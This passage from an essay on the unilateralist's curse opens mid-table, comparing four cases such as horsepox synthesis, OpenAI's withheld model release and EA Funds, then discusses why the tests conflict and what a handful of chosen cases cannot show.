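| Did the dissenter get a hearing? | Yes, but critics heard of the work too late to stop it | Leahy did. The Brown students got no reply to technical questions | Yes, but its effect on the funds is silent | Silent for small developers |
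| Was the warning specific? | Yes about the harm, no about who else could act | Yes about the harm, no about its timing | No | The remedies were. When restraint would end is unclear |
| Where do the tests conflict? | A specific warning from people with nothing to give up | A good fit and a real hearing, but an overestimated danger | An open discussion of an argument that often didn't fit | A plausible need to coordinate, urged by companies that could gain |

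The tests give conflicting results because they measure different things. OpenAI did reasonably well on most of them and still overestimated the danger. If the people who cited the curse in favour of EA Funds had persuaded every donor to use a central fund, they would have unintentionally concentrated power. Counting passes and failures would miss both problems, so it is better to ask which question matters most to the decision. In the horsepox case, the most important question was whether the research would help someone recreate smallpox, and Koblentz's lack of a laboratory was irrelevant to that.

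Four chosen cases can't show how common misuse of the curse is. All four left a public record because somebody objected, acted or argued openly. A dissenter who gives in to a gatekeeper may drop the plan quietly, and a dangerous finding withheld on principle may never become known. To estimate how often each happens, researchers would need to follow many proposals from the beginning, including those that people quietly gave up.
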